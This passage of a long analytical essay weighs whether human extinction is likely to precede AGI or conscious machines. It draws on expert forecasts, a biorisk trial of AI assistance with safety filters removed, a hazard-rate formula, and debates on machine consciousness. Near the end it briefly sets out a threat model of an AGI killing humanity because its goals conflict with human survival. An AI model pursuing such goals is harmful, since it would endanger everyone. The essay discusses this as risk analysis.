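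A newer survey of a different panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about catastrophe instead of extinction. In answers collected in May and June, experts considered a world in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The median expert gave a 15% chance that some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 10% chance that an AI-related one would. If AI progressed slowly, the AI-related figure fell to 2%. So even people who expect terrible disasters from other causes don't think those are likely to kill everyone.

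### Does today's AI make a deadly pandemic more likely?

AI could increase the risk from engineered pathogens before anyone builds AGI, by helping untrained people do what once took years in a laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

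Most of the experts expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's model o3 had already done it by April 2025. That summer, o3 was among the models available in a trial that tested how much such help benefits beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI, while the others could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters switched off.

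Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, and so did five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55% of the other group, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers about which pieces of DNA to use, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

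So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. When Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence about today's much stronger models or about people who already have some training.

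The experts in the earlier survey also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented people from getting round their safety measures and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would leave more than 99.99% of humanity alive, so even without safeguards, a fivefold rise in such epidemics needn't mean a fivefold rise in the risk of extinction.

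### Scaruffi's bet

In *Intelligence is not Artificial* (2018), the writer Piero Scaruffi argued that humanity "may actually go extinct before it even produces a single decent artificial intelligence". He based this on track records, writing that climate scientists rely on the same science that produced the telephone and the polio vaccine, while AI's main achievement was to win board games. He concluded that anyone who believed in superintelligent machines should believe ten times more strongly that humanity was in danger.

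If "decent" means capable of difficult and useful intellectual work, he has already lost the bet, because AI systems have since settled open problems in mathematics and completed paid freelance projects, and humanity has not died out. If it means AGI, the bet is still open, but he can no longer cite board games as evidence for his side.

Scaruffi also moves too quickly from harm to extinction. He mentions a heatwave that killed 15,000 people in France in 2003, about one in every 4,000 people there. He expects warming to make the planet unrecognisable, and says that climate scientists fear a collapse of civilisation. These outcomes are terrible, but far less severe than extinction. Even by the tournament experts' estimates, humanity would very probably survive the century, so Scaruffi can be right that humanity will die out first only if AGI takes much longer than that.

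His warnings about resources make a better case for a collapse that leaves survivors who can no longer build advanced machines.

### Would a collapse end AI research or delay it?

A collapse of civilization from which people never recovered would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. It would still keep AGI from ever being built, so the chance of extinction understates the chance that a disaster permanently prevents AGI. If people did recover, the collapse would only delay AGI.

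The population could recover fairly quickly by historical standards. If eight million people survived and their number grew by 1% a year, it would double about every 70 years and return to eight billion in roughly 700. At 0.1% a year, closer to the pace before modern medicine and industry, recovery would take about 7,000 years. Over those 7,000 years, the chance of natural extinction would be at most 8% under the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 a year, and less than 1% under the ceiling from the longer history of *Homo*. Survivors also wouldn't need eight billion people to industrialise. The world had only about a billion in 1800, when factories were already spreading in Britain.

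Fuel might be a bigger problem. Scaruffi points out that people used up the coal and oil that were easiest to reach, and that new wells have to be much deeper. Survivors might know from old maps where to find plenty of oil but be unable to reach it without modern drills. Phosphates, which farmers need for fertiliser, are limited too.

But a smaller population would need fewer resources, and ruined cities would contain huge amounts of steel and copper, already mined and refined. Survivors could get energy from rivers, wind and charcoal, and many early British factories ran on water power. Relying on these sources would probably make a second industrial revolution slower and more expensive. It is much less clear that it would make one impossible, though nobody has ever had to industrialise without easily mined coal.

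Survivors would also have to recover lost knowledge. Paper can last for centuries, but most hard disks fail within decades. Even good instructions may not be enough, because skilled people know much that they have never written down. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, all 153 beginners had the internet and a fully equipped laboratory, but only nine completed the core tasks in eight weeks. Making advanced computer chips is far harder and depends on specialised suppliers around the world.

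Survivors would have generations to practise, however, and those who grew up among broken refrigerators and computers would know that such machines could work. The first people to industrialise had no such examples. Knowing what to aim for would save survivors a lot of searching, even if they had to work out most of the details again.

### Fewer people, fewer researchers

Research could also slow without a disaster if people have fewer children. Scaruffi thinks a shrinking population is as dangerous as a growing one, since economies may collapse if there are too few young people. If women had 1.5 children each on average, the population would eventually shrink by about 1% a year. At that rate, it would take some 1,400 years to fall from eight billion to 5,000. Extinction this way seems very unlikely, because groups that kept having large families would make up more and more of the population.

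The effect on research could come much sooner. Progress slows as ideas get harder to find, but it never stops unless the number of researchers keeps falling, in which case it can. If the research workforce shrank by 1% a year forever, its total future work would equal only 100 years of work at its present size.

Suppose the first doubling of AI technology takes today's workforce two years, and each later doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. Five doublings would take 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 years of work. A sixth would bring the total to 126 years, which is more work than people would ever do. If AGI were six doublings away, people would never reach it, even if no catastrophe happened and no law of nature made AGI impossible.

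This holds only if the number of researchers falls as fast as the population. About one person in a thousand works in research, so a country that lost half its people could still have more researchers than before if it more than doubled the share who work in research. Machines may also do more of the research. A shrinking population is therefore a serious threat to building AGI mainly if AI systems never become good enough to replace the missing researchers.

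## Which is likely to come first, extinction or general AI?

Extinction from a cause other than AGI would prevent AGI only if it came first. The chance of that depends on the yearly risk of such an extinction and how many years pass before someone builds AGI. Informed estimates of the risk for this century range from about 0.1% to 3%.

### A formula for the race

A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Comparing the hazard rates of extinction and AGI is like drawing from a bag of 10,000 tickets, with "extinction" on one, "AGI" on 139 and nothing on the rest. Each year someone draws a ticket and, if it is blank, puts it back. Blank tickets only delay the result. The first ticket with a word on it is equally likely to be any of the 140, so the chance that extinction comes first is 1 in 140, or about 0.7%.

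The general formula follows the same logic. Let x be the hazard rate for extinction from causes other than AGI, and a the hazard rate for AGI. Assume that both stay constant and that neither affects the other. The chance that neither event has happened after t years is e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ᵃ⁾ᵗ. Multiplying this by x gives the rate at which extinction comes first at time t, and adding up over all times from zero to infinity gives

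P(extinction first) = ∫ x e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ᵃ⁾ᵗ dt = x / (x + a)

Forecasters usually give a median date for AGI, not a hazard rate. If the median wait is m years, then e⁻ᵃᵐ = ½, so a = ln 2 / m, or about 0.693 / m. A median wait of 50 years makes a about 0.0139, hence the 139 tickets. An extinction risk of 1% a century makes x about 0.0001. The table shows the chance that extinction comes first.

| Extinction risk per century | Median wait of 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
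|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.007% | 0.07% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 1% | 0.07% | 0.7% | 7% | 42% |
| 3% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 69% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 7% | 43% | 88% |

The bottom row is close to Ord's combined figure for existential catastrophes from causes other than AI, which include collapses without recovery.

If the wait for AGI becomes ten times as long, extinction becomes about ten times as likely to come first, as long as the percentages are small. A limit on human ability could therefore matter even if it only delayed AGI. Suppose ideas got so hard to find that the median wait was 500 years instead of 50. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1% a century, the chance that people would die out first would rise from 0.7% to 7%.

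### If AGI is out of reach

If people can never build AGI, a is zero and the formula gives x / x = 1. Extinction is then certain to come first, however small the yearly risk, as long as that risk never falls. But if the risk were 1% a century, humanity would still have an even chance of lasting another 6,900 years and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 100,000.

The certainty disappears if people keep making the world safer. If the risk of extinction were 1% this century and halved every century after that, the total risk would be about 2%. The halving couldn't go on forever on Earth, because the sun will eventually make the planet uninhabitable, but people might have moved elsewhere by then. In that case, humanity might never build AGI and never die out.

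Nobody knows for sure whether AGI is within reach. Let q be the probability that it is impossible or permanently beyond human ability. With constant hazard rates,

P(extinction first) = q + (1 − q) × x / (x + a)

If q is 5%, the median wait is otherwise 50 years and the extinction risk is 1% a century, this comes to

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0072 ≈ 0.057

or 5.7%, nearly all of it from q. Doubling the extinction risk would raise the answer only to about 6.4%, while doubling q would raise it to 10.6%. So unless q is tiny, it matters much more whether people are able to build AGI at all than exactly how dangerous the world is.

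Most of that 5.7% comes from extinction more than a century away, though. The chance that humanity dies out within the next hundred years and before building AGI is only about 0.6%, because humanity would probably survive the century even if AGI were out of reach.

A long wait without AGI should also raise our estimate of q. Going 200 years without AGI is certain if it is out of reach, but has only a 1 in 16 chance if it is within reach with a median wait of 50 years. Someone who starts with q at 5% should therefore raise it to about 46% after 200 years of serious but unsuccessful effort.

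### When forecasters expect AGI

The formula requires an estimate of how long AGI would take to arrive if nothing killed everyone first. Surveys of AI researchers ask for roughly this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, and its forecasts assume that science continues undisrupted.

That survey belongs to a series in which the research group AI Impacts asks researchers when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the typical answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. In eight years, the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. Only 10% of the researchers invited to the latest survey replied,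 and it probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their work.

Some forecasts from 2026 are later than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

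This panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. About a year after the report, Alpoge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the seven. If the chance were the same each year, 60% by 2040 would imply only about 6% in the first year.

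One surprise is weak evidence, but other forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders a little faster. A group in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* predicted scores on tests of AI research skills well, and 90% of its members expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040. People who predict next year's test scores correctly may still be wrong about AGI, but this record is a reason to take early dates seriously.

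The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gives some of the earliest forecasts for AGI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. By then, a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is more than AGI requires. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

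The AI Futures forecast relies mainly on METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of this speedup by November. They extrapolated from the new figures in several ways and mostly got dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. But these methods share much of their evidence, so the similar dates are weaker support for the forecast than they seem.

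The group has changed its forecasts a lot in a year. An update at the end of December 2025 put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), project leader Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November revision followed within three months. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but forecasts that shift this easily could also be reversed.

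Critics have attacked the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's report, and that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. Recent gains have also depended on huge increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue. These are good reasons to doubt that one company's speed-up will become a runaway process next year, but much weaker reasons to expect AGI to take centuries.

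Other dissent is milder. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories. The academics may know less about the newest models, or the laboratory staff may overrate their own work.

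AI could also become able to do most tasks without an intelligence explosion. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI's answers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in summer 2025, with little sign of sudden jumps. If the trend continues, AI will do most such tasks to a minimally acceptable standard by 2030, with success rates of 88–97%. That would fall short of AGI, but it suggests that even steady progress may not take very long to get there.

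### How the definition changes the answer

In the December 2024 survey, researchers who were asked when machines could take over every *occupation* gave a median of 2098, 56 years later than the date for every *task*. This makes little sense, since a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the gap in the 2023 survey was more than 69 years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations, and finds that the earlier dates have been reported far more widely.

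The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost at most five times as much as human labour. A machine that matched an ordinary accountant, lawyer and engineer at ten times their wages would not qualify, although it would be AGI by the definition based on performance alone.

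The next table shows the chance that extinction comes before AGI under each forecast, counting from the end of 2026. These figures hold if hazard rates are constant, the extinction risk is 1% a century, and humans are able to build AGI.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median date | Chance that extinction comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 2027–2028 | 0.01–0.03% |
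| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | 0.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals at affordable cost | 2050, if before 2100 | 0.3% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 | 1% |

If Brockman and Huang are right that AGI has already arrived, the chance that extinction comes first is zero. The definition of AGI can therefore make a large relative difference to that chance, but AGI is still much more likely to come first in every row.

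A q of just 2% would add more than any of these rows. The panel's answers put a rough ceiling on q. Someone who gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 can give at most a 20% chance that AGI is out of reach, and should give less, because the remaining 20% also has to cover a later arrival, a ban, a disaster and a panel that can't agree.

### Where the formula misleads

Hazard rates are unlikely to stay constant. With a constant hazard rate for AGI and a median date of 2050, the chance of AGI would reach 25% by about 2036 and 75% by about 2074. The panel's dates for those chances, 2039 and 2065, are closer together, so its experts expect the rate to start lower and then rise. This matters little to the answer because, when the extinction risk is small and steady, the chance that extinction comes first is roughly the annual extinction risk multiplied by the average wait for AGI in years, whatever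 the pattern of arrival.

The average wait for AGI can be much longer than the median, however. If there is a 90% chance that AGI takes five years and a 10% chance that it takes a thousand, the median wait is five years but the average is about 105. With an extinction risk of 1% a century, the chance that extinction comes first is then about 1%, compared with 0.07% in the first table. Even a forecaster who is nearly sure that AGI is close should therefore consider how long it would take if they are wrong.

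If general AI takes centuries to build, the chance that extinction comes first also depends on risks that nobody has estimated. The forecasting tournament's figures stop at 2100, so the columns for 500 and 5,000 years assume that later centuries will be as dangerous as this one. Biotechnology could raise the risk, and better vaccines or settlements away from Earth could lower it.

The two hazard rates aren't independent either. Governments that fear one another may build more weapons and also hurry to build AGI. If this doubled both rates, both events would tend to come sooner, but the chance that extinction came first would stay the same, because the formula depends only on the ratio of x to a. A war that destroyed chip factories could raise x and lower a at the same time, which would make extinction more likely to come first.

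AI can raise both the risk of extinction and the rate of progress towards AGI before anyone builds AGI. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that a Lancet commission said malicious use of AI, particularly to make biological weapons, could cause extinction within 75 years, although it considered the probability low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts give a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. If one in ten such catastrophes killed everyone, and none of them required AGI, this would add 0.2 percentage points to the risk of extinction by 2050, nearly doubling the 0.24% implied by a risk of 1% a century. Both assumptions are probably too gloomy, but they show how AI could speed up progress towards AGI without proportionally improving the odds that it arrives before extinction.

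A deliberate halt, by contrast, lowers a without raising x. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress, who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. At an extinction risk of 1% a century, a 20-year halt would raise the chance that extinction comes before AGI by about 0.2 percentage points. A permanent ban would have the same effect on the formula as AGI being beyond human ability.

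The formula leaves out whatever AGI might do after it arrives, so it doesn't show that a halt would be dangerous overall. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. If 20 years of safety research cut that to 9%, it would remove five times as much risk as the delay added, though the 10% includes some outcomes in which people survive.

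## Could humanity be gone before any machine can feel?

The first machine that can feel might arrive before AGI, long after it or never, because the definition of AGI covers only what a machine can do. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defines a thing as conscious if there is something it is like to be that thing. There is probably something it is like to be a bat, but not a stone. A machine could do an accountant's whole job without being conscious in this sense.

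Most AI researchers seem to accept that an AI system could do demanding work without subjective experience. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. Most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books, but there was no majority among the researchers for any ability on the survey's list.

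It is also harder to say whether a machine could feel. Anyone can check whether a machine performs like a person, but there is no agreed test for feeling, and philosophers disagree about whether running the right program would be enough to produce it.

### The Chinese room and the abacus

In 1980 Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook. People outside push Chinese characters through a slot. He knows no Chinese, but he uses the book to look up which characters to push back, and the people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. He could carry out any computer program by hand in this way. Since neither he nor the room as a whole understands Chinese, he concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He later applied the argument to consciousness too.

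The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, objects that Searle assumes that nothing in the room understands. To match one of today's language models, the man in the room would have to follow hundreds of trillions of instructions without a mistake, which would take tens of thousands of lifetimes. Readers picture him leafing through a thick book, and our intuitions are a poor guide to a process so much larger. Schwitzgebel claims only that Searle hasn't shown that the room wouldn't understand. Searle also limited his argument to digital computers, so it doesn't apply to other kinds of artificial mind.

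Block's objection is about how a machine carries out its computations. He explained in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll that an abacus and an electronic calculator can do the same sum by different mechanisms. The mechanism doesn't matter for addition, but it might for consciousness. For example, a computer can simulate water freezing without producing any ice.

Block thinks the relevant mechanism might be the brain's mixture of electrical signals within cells and chemical signals between them. He mentions evidence that comb jellies, a very old group of sea animals, once had a purely electrical nervous system and never gave rise to more complex animals. He calls this speculation. He considers it about as plausible that consciousness requires biology as that it doesn't, but says he doesn't have strong evidence that it does. If a silicon device used similar mechanisms, he would accept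 that it might be conscious.

### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

Chalmers argues that any system with the same detailed organisation as a conscious brain would have the same experiences, whatever it was made of. His best-known argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that surgeons replace a woman's neurons one by one with silicon chips, and that each chip responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did.
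2. Her behaviour stays the same, because the rest of her brain receives the same signals. If she has a toothache, she complains about it just as much.
3. If silicon couldn't support feeling, her pain might fade as the chips took over.
4. Halfway through, she would have only a faint ache. She would be paying full attention to it and thinking clearly, yet would sincerely insist that it was agony.
5. It is hard to believe that anyone could be so wrong about her own pain, so it probably doesn't fade.

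In another version, a switch passes control back and forth between her brain and a silicon copy. If the copy had different experiences, her experience would change dramatically with every flick of the switch without her ever noticing.

Seth replies that people often miss changes in what they see. But according to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical essay on his article, experiments on this involve changes people weren't attending to, whereas Chalmers's patient is attending to hers. Schwitzgebel makes a better objection, that what she says is no evidence that she still feels anything, because the chips guarantee she will say the same things whether or not she does.

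The chips might also be impossible to make. The philosopher Rosa Cao points out that neurons respond to far more than the signals from their neighbours. Nitric oxide, for example, passes through cell membranes and affects what happens inside. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. A replacement that did all this might have to be another living neuron. This is a good objection to using the thought experiment to show that silicon can feel, but it doesn't refute Chalmers's claim that a perfect copy would feel if somebody managed to make one.

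His argument also offers little help with language models, since nobody copied their organisation from a brain.

### Does feeling require life?

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. Programmers can move software from one computer to another because they designed it to be separate from the hardware. Seth sees no such division in the brain, where thinking is inseparable from chemistry, growth and the work each cell does to stay alive. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present path but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things. He also allows that life might not need to be carbon-based.

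Others have defended similar views. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that an organism builds its own body and has a stake in surviving, while training an AI only adjusts numbers on hardware that has no stake in the program's survival. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025), Buonomano thinks that consciousness depends on processes that unfold continuously in time. That would rule out consciousness in digital computers, which work in separate steps, but perhaps not in other machines.

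The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* has published Seth's article with 50 commentaries and his response. One commentator, Leonard Dung, points out that the argument works only if living things alone can have a certain feature and consciousness requires that feature. Seth suggests several candidates for this feature, including autopoiesis, the way organisms continually rebuild and maintain themselves.

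Both claims are hard to defend for autopoiesis. Schwitzgebel describes a solar-powered robot that looks for energy, replaces its faulty parts and repairs its shell. Such a robot seems to meet the minimum standard for autopoiesis without being alive. Another commentator, Matthias Michel, observes that people's bodies regulate themselves during dreamless sleep, so self-maintenance doesn't distinguish conscious states from unconscious ones. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, thinks the view is indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but he too doubts that most of Seth's candidates are unique to living things.

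Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, ask how anyone could test the view that consciousness depends on biology. If biology matters even when a chip could process information in exactly the same way, a patient with such a chip in her brain would pass every test of consciousness that she passed before, so no experiment could show that she had lost it. If biology matters because it allows kinds of information processing that machines can't manage, researchers could test that claim, but it would be compatible with the idea that consciousness is a form of computation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) similarly notes that a different material might in principle have the same causal powers as living tissue.

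Klatzmann and Doerig admit that an untestable claim can still be true. The critics have shown that the case for biological naturalism is incomplete, but Chalmers's argument doesn't prove it false. These objections don't affect the definition of AGI, so P(possible) should be lower for a digital mind than for AGI. If feeling does require life, engineers might still grow an artificial organism that could feel, but it wouldn't be a computer system and so wouldn't count as a digital mind.

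### What 67 experts expected

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) put the question to 67 people in February and March 2025. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers, scientists and other academics, seven professional forecasters, and four people who claimed no specific expertise.

The questionnaire, *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (2025), had participants count only minds that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. A machine that could feel only as much as a mouse wouldn't qualify, so the first machine to feel anything could arrive earlier than these forecasts suggest. To show they had understood, participants also had to identify which of four systems were digital minds, and it was incorrect to include an AI that could do virtually every economically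 useful task.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% |
| Will anyone ever create one? | 73% |
| Will one exist by 2030? | 20% |
| By 2040? | 40% |
| By 2050? | 50% |
| By 2100? | 65% |

These numbers may be too high. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups that study digital minds, and most participants had some connection to communities that take the idea seriously, such as effective altruism. The median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among researchers on digital minds but 15% among forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few for a firm conclusion, but the gap suggests that the choice of participants strongly affected the results.

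The drop from 90% to 73% reflects everything that could prevent people from creating a digital mind even if one is possible. Some participants thought it would be difficult, or that work on AGI might not lead to one. Others mentioned regulation, a major technological setback or a decision not to create beings we would have obligations to. When participants explained their dates, the barrier they mentioned most often by far was an earlier catastrophe, such as extinction or a loss of control to AI.

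It is tempting to divide 73 by 90 and conclude that the experts gave digital minds an 81% chance of being created if they are possible. But medians don't work that way. Suppose three experts answer as follows:

| Expert | Possible | Ever created | Created, if possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| B | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| C | 100% | 73% | 73% |

The medians of the first two columns are 90% and 73%, as in the survey, but the median of the last column is 90%. So we can't work out from the survey exactly how much of the doubt is about practical obstacles, let alone how much is about extinction.

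Dreksler and colleagues found similar dates with a larger and more representative sample. Among both AI researchers and the American public, the median respondent expected an even chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. But people who answered in years couldn't choose "never", which may have made the dates too early. When asked separately how likely it was that such AI would never exist, researchers gave a median of 10% and the public gave 25%. The researchers' mean was much higher, at 29%, so a minority must have been fairly confident that it will never happen.

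### Which comes first?

In Caviola and Saad's survey, 89% of participants thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. The median estimate of the chance that they would was 27.5%. This estimate is low partly because it allows for the possibility that nobody ever creates a digital mind.

Participants had other reasons too. Companies have stronger incentives to build AGI than to build something that feels, and an AGI could help people work out how to make a digital mind. On the other side, some pointed out that feeling may take less intelligence than AGI does, and that a digital mind probably wouldn't need a robot body, while AGI would need one for some jobs. (The survey's definition of AGI covered almost all economically valuable tasks, including physical ones.)

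Adding human extinction gives four main possibilities:

| Order of events | Does a machine ever feel? |
|---|---|
| A feeling machine arrives while people are alive | Yes |
| People die out before building AGI or a feeling machine | No |
| People build an AGI that feels nothing, then die out, and the AGI later makes a feeling machine | Yes |
| People build an AGI that feels nothing, then die out, and the AGI never makes one | No |

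For humanity to die out before building either machine, something other than AGI would have to kill it. If the median date for the first digital mind is 2050 and the extinction risk is 1% a century, the race formula gives about a 0.3% chance that humanity dies out before building one. That assumes digital minds are possible and within human ability. The experts' median leaves a 10% chance that they are impossible, which is a much bigger reason to expect no machine to feel in humanity's lifetime than the risk of early extinction from a natural disaster or nuclear war.

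### Extinction caused by a machine that feels nothing

To kill everyone, an AGI would need only the ability and a goal that human survival interfered with. It wouldn't need feelings, just as a chess program doesn't need to dislike its opponent to take a queen.

Estimates of this risk vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, which ended before ChatGPT came out, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The 10% medians in newer surveys also cover disasters that some people would survive.

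Here is a rough calculation. If there is a 27.5% chance that a digital mind arrives before AGI, there is a 72.5% chance that it doesn't. Suppose that an AGI that causes extinction does so soon after it arrives, and that the two questions are independent. The AI experts' 3% then gives

0.03 × 0.725 ≈ 0.022

or about a 2% chance that AGI wipes out humanity before any digital mind exists. The superforecasters' figure gives about 0.3%. Both results are probably too high for the risk estimates they start from, because the AGI might itself be the first machine to feel, and because people might have decades after AGI to build a digital mind. Even so, on the experts' figure, AGI is several times more likely than all other causes of extinction to kill everyone before a machine can feel, provided that digital minds are within reach.

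Whether anything on Earth besides surviving animals ever felt again would then depend largely on what the AGI did. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants thought AI systems might make themselves conscious out of curiosity, or create digital minds for some other reason. Feeling might also emerge as a side effect of building more capable systems. Other participants thought a superintelligence might have no reason to create digital minds, or might regard human interest in consciousness as a passing phase.

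Extinction would also remove much of the demand for machines that can feel, since participants expected people to want digital companions, digital children and copies of their own minds. But an AGI that could keep its power stations and factories running might have millions of years to experiment. If feeling required living tissue, it could try to grow some.

At least some participants counted minds that AI systems might create after taking power from humans, so the experts' 73% isn't the chance that people will live to see a digital mind.

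### Has it already happened?

In a 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that some AI system already had subjective experience, and the median member of the public gave 5%. The experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad gave a 4.5% chance that a digital mind would exist by the end of 2025. Both surveys predate today's models. In 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that AI systems were already conscious, though most experts disagreed.

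Asking a machine whether it can feel doesn't help much. Schwitzgebel compares language models to viceroy butterflies, which evolved to look like poisonous monarchs. A bird that knew this would need evidence other than the wings to tell whether a viceroy was poisonous too. Similarly, he argues, developers train language models to produce text like ours, so a model's statement that it is in pain is poor evidence either way.

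The standard for calling a machine conscious may also have risen. One consideration in Caviola and Saad's survey was that people might have judged today's systems conscious if those systems had suddenly appeared ten years ago. Because the systems improved gradually, people got used to each new ability and decided that consciousness must require something more. That could be a reasonable correction, since people have learned how much a machine can do without any obvious sign of feeling, or it could be a way to avoid ever admitting that machines have become conscious.

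In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, both groups gave a median estimate of 60% for the chance that we would be able to tell if an AI system had subjective experience. Schwitzgebel is more pessimistic. He expects people to make thousands or millions of systems whose subjective experience is disputed before anyone knows whether they have it. He sees some hope in the history of the thermometer. Its inventors had no accurate thermometer to check theirs against and no good theory of temperature. They compared how warm things felt with how much fluids expanded, used each to correct the other, and slowly improved both.

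Researchers might do something similar with people's reports of their experiences and the brain activity that accompanies them, then extend the method to other animals and eventually to machines. Schwitzgebel thinks this could work if consciousness is a single natural phenomenon, but he expects it to take much longer than building machines that many people believe are conscious.

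## Do general arguments about civilisations suggest that extinction comes first?

Three well-known arguments concern how long civilisations last in general, rather than particular dangers such as nuclear weapons or viruses. If one of them showed that civilisations like ours usually die out early, extinction might come before AGI even though forecasters consider the known dangers fairly small.

### The simulation argument

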